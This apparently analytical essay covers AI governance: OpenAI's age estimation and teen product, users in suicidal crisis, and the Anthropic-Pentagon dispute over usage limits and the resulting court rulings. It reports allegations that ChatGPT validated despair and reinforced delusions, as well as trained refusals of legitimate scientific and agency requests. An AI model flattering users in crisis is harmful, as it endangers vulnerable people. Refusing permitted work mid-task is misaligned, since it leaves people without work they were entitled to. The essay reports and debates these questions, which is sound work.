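The presumption that people are the best judges of their own interests is weaker for children, and almost everyone accepts that adults may overrule a thirteen-year-old for her own good. Parents and legislatures have a better claim to do this than a company does, but the company is often the only one present in the conversation, and it has difficulty knowing which users are children.

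OpenAI uses software to estimate users' ages. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* reports that insiders told the Wall Street Journal the software mistook minors for adults 12% of the time. At that rate, if ten million minors used ChatGPT, 1.2 million would get access to whatever it offered adults. OpenAI could demand stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but then it would treat more adults as children until they proved their age, perhaps by providing identification. Some adults already complain that ChatGPT mistakes them for teenagers. Protecting minors therefore means that adults lose some freedom or privacy, and a developer can defend this as preventing harm to others without claiming to know what is good for adults.

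In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested it and found that it failed in five key areas. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the promised protections were not working as OpenAI had described. Parents who relied on the published standard would have had weaker protections than they expected.

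Adults in a crisis are harder to classify. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A person in that state may ask for something tonight and be horrified a month later that she was given it. The argument for acting on what people would want on reflection is more convincing here than almost anywhere else, because many people who survive a crisis say afterwards that they are glad someone stepped in. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently" from others.

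A model can decline to give a user in crisis information about methods of self-harm and still keep talking, ask whether she is safe and help her reach another person. A bare refusal may leave her alone at the worst moment. Agreement is a particular danger, because a model that has learned to validate people's feelings may validate despair. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also claim OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that this reinforced delusions. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are right, ChatGPT followed users' wishes too closely when users in crisis needed a standard stricter than those wishes.

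## AI developers and elected government: the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute

An adult who wants erotica from ChatGPT can only complain or use another product. In 2025 Anthropic had a more powerful customer, the US military, whose civilian leaders answer to an elected president. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

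Anthropic's standard was stricter than the government's on those two uses. Pentagon officials would say it was looser about the danger that soldiers might die because a tool they relied on would not work.

### From a contract to a ban

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic, whose terms for the military already permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations, agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two limits. Amodei spent the winter exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under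 secretary.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Around the same time, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's part in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but some officials had begun to wonder whether they could depend on Claude.

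Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The California court later pointed out that the supply chain label implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied the company was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

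The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and ordered military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, accepting lawful use as the standard. Sam Altman said the agreement also reflected human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

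Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Congress requires designations under these laws to be challenged in different courts. A federal trial court in California heard the challenge to the designation under the older law and to the announcements of 27 February. The challenge to the designation under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went straight to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so the D.C. judges were not reviewing the California decision.

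On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
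| What might they do? | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond beforehand? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |

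Lin held that the older law is aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a company that argues openly about contract terms is not an adversary. Katsas did not dispute this, but he thought the 2018 Act was broader because someone can "manipulate" a product for good reasons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in his view it manipulates how Claude works. RedState quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that it does so "with noble intentions", but under his reading the Pentagon needs to show only what a supplier does to its product, whatever the supplier's reasons.

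Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she argued that because "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, it should cover only subversive or deceptive acts like them. Otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. National Law Review itself adds that, on the majority's reading, a software company might also be a supply chain risk because of an ordinary feature that lets it cut off customers who don't pay.

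The judges' disagreement about free speech is harder to trace to the wording of the laws, because it concerns why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept expanding its business with the company, and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause. Lin observed that the two limits had also been in place for years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high security clearance and raised no alarm. The Pentagon first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the newspapers, and Michael's memo justifying it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

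The timing can't settle this, because Amodei both refused the clause and publicly criticised the government in his statement of 26 February. Lin was also judging more than Katsas was, including the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in any statute. An order that broad is easier to explain as a punishment than as a way of buying reliable software.

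### The government's case

An officer planning an operation has to know what each piece of equipment will do. If a drone's software refuses an order halfway through a rescue, the people waiting for it suffer. The majority accepted this worry as reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms.

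The Pentagon also could not be sure that Anthropic would stop at two limits. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If a military builds its planning around a model for five years, the model's developer gains bargaining power each year.

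Someone also has to decide whether a particular operation crosses a limit. A commander may have to act on a case that falls between monitoring the phones of ten suspects, which is not mass surveillance, and monitoring ten million people, which is. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic disputes that it wanted this role. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that it had offered contract language disclaiming the role, according to the essay *Anthropic vs DoW 6: The Court Rules*. Even without such calls, a company that can sue or end the contract when it thinks a customer has crossed a limit has some power over how the limit is interpreted.

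The democratic argument doesn't depend on how well Claude works. Voters chose the president, who appointed Hegseth, and can remove the president's party at the next election, but nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Altman made a similar point about OpenAI, saying "we are not elected". Under Huntington's objective civilian control, even a general has to carry out a lawful order he thinks unwise, so it would be odd if the general's software supplier could block it. In Dahl's terms, a company that decided which lawful acts of government were too dangerous would look like a guardian.

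Some people who share Anthropic's fears think a contract is the wrong place to address them. A restriction in Anthropic's terms binds only people who use Claude. The Pentagon had a replacement supplier within hours, so Anthropic's refusal by itself protected nobody from surveillance using another model. A company can also change its rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause training. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind every agency, whichever model it bought, and people could go to court if an agency broke it.

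### Anthropic's case

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, defended Anthropic by arguing that declining to sell something is not governing. People have to obey a government's rules, but Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to do everything it could lawfully do before, with any other supplier's model or none. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

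Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. For lethal autonomous warfare, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. This is a claim about what the product can do, which a manufacturer is well placed to make. A company that makes car tyres may refuse to sell them for use on aircraft without claiming any authority over the air force.

Amodei argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". An agency might lawfully hold a person's travel records, purchases and public posts. When staff had to read such records themselves, they could build detailed profiles of only a few people, but a model could build one for everybody. Each step might still be legal, so "all lawful uses" would permit something that legislators never had to consider.

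Anthropic has less authority when it argues about surveillance than when it argues about weapons. The company knows a lot about what Claude can infer from large sets of records, and legislators should hear it. But it has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans ought to give up for security. Its refusal must therefore rest on the narrower claim that it need not take part in something it thinks is wrong while the public decides. The rule that a lawyer may not help a client forge a will is only a partial precedent, because forgery is already illegal.

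Anthropic's supporters also object to the size of the penalty. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, which nobody in the case disputed. Seventeen former national security officials, including the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, argued in a brief that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before producing reasons for it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that no company can promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. Anthropic had told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had still reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion, though Lin had by then blocked the broadest of the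 orders. A smaller developer with one large government customer might give up its safeguards sooner.

### Which side speaks for the public?

Winning an election gives a government the authority to make decisions, but it doesn't show that voters agree with each one. Few Americans can have been thinking about the terms of AI contracts when they voted in 2024.

General polls on AI are of limited help here. In the AP-NORC poll, a large majority wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Hegseth could cite that result to support the government's role, and Anthropic could cite it to support human control. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, which included choices about warfare, suggests that people care more about what the rules are for than about who writes them.

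A poll about the dispute would have to explain what the law permits. A pollster could get a majority for either side by choosing how to describe it. "All lawful uses" sounds harmless to someone who assumes that mass surveillance is illegal, and "an AI company's veto over the military" sounds outrageous to someone who doesn't know the company offered to leave.

### Refusing to take part and imposing a risk

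The case depends on the difference between refusing to take part in something and imposing a risk on other people. If the island's army asks the ferry company to carry ammunition, the company can refuse, and the army can hire another boat. If the company agrees and stacks the shells under the passenger deck, it exposes people to a danger they did not choose. It would need their agreement, or the authority of a law, to do that. Refusing requires much less, because it leaves everyone in roughly the same position as before.

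A developer that builds models faster than the public wants is imposing a risk, and Anthropic can't defend doing so by saying that a private company may do as it likes. That defence is much stronger when Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to the Pentagon for a certain purpose. The two limits took nothing away from the Pentagon, because the existing terms had never permitted either use. If Anthropic had agreed to both uses, it would have helped to impose a risk on the people under surveillance or in the path of the weapons.

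The same distinction between refusing to take part and interfering with others applies to the Pentagon. When it stops buying Claude, it is refusing to take part, and Anthropic has no more right to a contract than the Pentagon has to Claude. When Hegseth told a uniform maker, say, that it could no longer use Claude to write its invoices, he was interfering in a transaction between two other parties. Excluding Claude from contractors' military work falls between these cases, because the Pentagon has an interest in what goes into the systems it buys, but the exclusion also affects businesses that had no part in the dispute.

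### A supplier that is hard to replace

A company's refusal is harmless only if the customer can manage without the company. If an island has one ferry and the army needs to cross tonight, the ferry company's refusal may leave people on the far shore undefended. They are then worse off than if the company had never existed, because the army would have bought its own boat.

The risk to soldiers when a developer withdraws its model depends largely on how much notice it gives. If the Pentagon needs six months to replace the model, an overnight withdrawal leaves a six-month gap, but there is hardly any gap if the developer gives six months' notice and helps with the transfer. Anthropic offered to help, and the Pentagon set a deadline of about six months for removing Claude. Hegseth had also told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI soon agreed to supply the Pentagon.

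But Claude may have been harder to replace than he suggested. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity. According to Lin, officials from several agencies were soon discussing how to use it, and press reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. If one company's model were far ahead of all others, its refusal could leave the government unable to do some things at all.

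A similar problem would arise if every leading developer adopted the same two limits. Each could say that it was only declining to sell, but together they would have made a rule for the country that no legislature had passed. Elected officials would then have a stronger case for building their own model or asking Congress to compel a sale. Compelling a sale would have a drawback too, because it would force a company to take part in something it had judged unsafe. A government that wanted to force a sale should at least have to persuade a legislature in public, which Hegseth did not have to do.

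### A limit trained into the model

If an officer breaks the terms of Anthropic's contract, Claude keeps working and lawyers deal with the breach later. A limit trained into the model can stop Claude in the middle of a task, when the people relying on it may have no alternative. If they did not know about the limit, the company has imposed a risk on them, as the ferry company would if it fitted an engine that cut out in high waves and told nobody.

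Lin found that the two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or change a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Katsas, by contrast, stressed that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery, but that the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The refusals at the unnamed agency resemble an episode that Lin discussed at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The ordinary commercial model declined some of the scientists' questions there, and Anthropic worked with the centers to fix the problem.

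Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model can have trained habits that nobody wrote into a contract. That makes testing more important. A model that refused one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind would have only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 of them without a refusal. A Pentagon tester who saw no refusals in 3,000 realistic trials could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. The test works only if the trials resemble real operations and the model does not change afterwards. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before approving it, so they could find most trained limits before anyone's life depended on the model.

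Testing would not reliably reveal a limit that a developer had deliberately hidden. The government said it feared this, arguing that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". It had no evidence that Anthropic had done so, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. But its objection to hidden limits seems right in principle. A developer that discloses a trained limit and lets the customer test for it is still declining to supply something, whereas concealing the limit takes a decision away from the customer.

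The argument about unpredictability also helps Anthropic more than the government acknowledged. At the May hearing, Katsas summed up the Pentagon's remaining concern as "The model is unpredictable." If officers can't trust a model to keep following orders during an operation, they have a good reason not to let it choose whom to kill. In its closing passage, the majority recognised both the danger of a model shutting down in battle and the danger of a model inventing targets.

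### What the rulings decide

The D.C. Circuit held that the 2018 Act allows Hegseth to exclude a supplier whose product might not work as the Pentagon wants, whatever the supplier's motives. The ruling concerns the government's power to choose what it buys and does not require Anthropic to sell Claude without the two limits. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to accept those limits, and neither court decided whether they are wise.

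Katsas wrote that "in our Republic, it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. This is hard to dispute as a statement about who commands the armed forces, and Amodei had said much the same. But it does not follow that a private company must help with whatever balance they strike. The statement also omits Congress, which could prohibit either use for every agency and supplier, expressly permit both, or rewrite the 2018 Act to cover only hostile conduct. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the Act's legislative record already points to threats quite unlike an open disagreement over terms.

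The D.C. ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That is surprising, because the panel itself had written of "profoundly difficult questions" about a new technology, though the government can answer that the legal point is only the meaning of one word. Morse expects a rehearing because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court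 had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.
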